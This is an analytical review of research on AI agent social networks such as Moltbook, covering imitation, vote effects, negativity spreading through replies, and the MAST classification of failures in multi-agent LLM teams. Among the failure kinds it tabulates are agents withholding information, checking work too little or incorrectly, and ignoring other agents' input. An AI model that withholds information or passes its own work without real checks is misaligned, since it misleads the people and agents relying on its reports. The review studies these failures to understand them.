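Li, Han and colleagues conclude that submolts attract and keep similar agents more than they change them. But an agent can read a submolt before it first posts there and imitate what it finds. This comparison would count that rapid influence as attraction.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the agent's writing did not become more similar to the post it had commented on, and the results looked much the same for random posts from the same day. This test would have detected strong, lasting imitation, but it might miss the adoption of a single claim. If one of the 20 later posts repeated the claim, and its similarity to the original was 0.9 instead of 0.2, the average would rise by only 0.035.

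Li, Li and Zhou found that votes had no detectable effect on the content of later posts either. Feng, Huang and colleagues disagree, reporting that 71 per cent of agents wrote posts that matched their stated persona less closely after their most upvoted post. However, the match was already declining with time, and the many trading commands could have lowered it further. Li, Li and Zhou's result is more convincing because they compared it with randomly shuffled votes.

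### Negative posts and their replies

Replies show more direct effects, because an agent that replies has presumably just read the post. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) classified 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments as negative, neutral or positive. Negative posts received 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones. The table compares the replies to negative messages with what would be expected if replies were matched to messages at random.

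| Reply to a negative message | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 30% | 53% | 17% |
| Random matching | 20% | 54% | 27% |

Ben chaabane and colleagues found that most replies to negative messages are neutral. The neutral share is almost the same under random matching, so it is weak evidence for their conclusion that agents neutralise negativity. Replies to negative messages are also more often negative, and less often positive, than under random matching. Some negativity therefore carries over, unless the message and the reply are both negative because of their shared subject. When the researchers removed the most active tenth of agents, the negative share fell to 23 per cent, so a minority of accounts probably produced much of the effect.

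Feng, Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern for open hostility. On average, 13.7 per cent of the comments under hostile posts were hostile, compared with 3.6 per cent under other posts. A contentious subject could again explain part of the difference.

Even if all of it is contagion, the chains are short. A negative post receives 1.54 comments on average, of which about 0.46 are negative. Comments receive only about 0.13 replies each. If negative comments draw replies at the same rate as others, each produces about 0.04 further negative ones. This rough reproduction number is far below 1. It counts only replies, so it would miss an agent that read a negative post and then wrote one of its own elsewhere. But the average mood of posts correlated no more strongly with that of the next day's comments (0.54) than with that of the same day's (0.55), so Ben chaabane and colleagues found no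 sign of delayed spread across the platform.

### How many team failures involve propagation?

Moltbook agents mostly talk, and a false claim there seldom ruins shared work. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, by contrast, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 runs in which teams of agents, built with seven frameworks, worked on coding, mathematics and general tasks. Experts read 150 runs and defined 14 kinds of failure, a classification called MAST, and OpenAI's o1 model then labelled all 1,642 runs. The percentages for the 14 kinds add up to 100, so they are evidently shares of all recorded failures, not of runs. The table lists eight of the 14 kinds.

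| Kind of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Not recognising that the task is complete | 12.4% |
| Not following the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| Checking the work incorrectly | 9.1% |
| Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Withholding information | 0.85% |

MAST has no category for adopting a colleague's error, so it cannot be used to count the failures that involved propagation. The last two rows cover rare cases in which useful information failed to spread. The first four rows make up 53 per cent of failures and describe mistakes an agent can make on its own. This suggests that teams often fail in ways other than cascades, and that cascades may not be the main way they fail.

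However, the categories mostly describe symptoms. If the planner in the five-agent team asks for the wrong version of pandas, an annotator using MAST might record that the coder did not follow the task's requirements and that the reviewer checked the work incorrectly. Neither label would show that both mistakes began with the planner's message. Failures of checking, 17.3 per cent in total, could include many such cases or very few.

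The mix of failures also depends on how the agents work together. The agents in the teams that Cemri and colleagues studied shared a workspace and a process. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that work for different people and keep private information. Three MAST categories do not arise among these agents: repeated steps, lost conversation history and conversation resets. These make up 20.7 per cent of the failures that Cemri and colleagues recorded. Other failures occur only when agents work for different people or have private information.

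Cemri and colleagues published their runs, so other researchers could relabel them to trace how errors spread, marking each false claim, the agent that first asserted it, and every later agent that relied on it. Unlike the Moltbook archives, a complete run shows which messages each agent had received. Researchers could therefore compare how often agents made the same mistake after reading the false claim with how often agents on the same base model made it without reading the claim.
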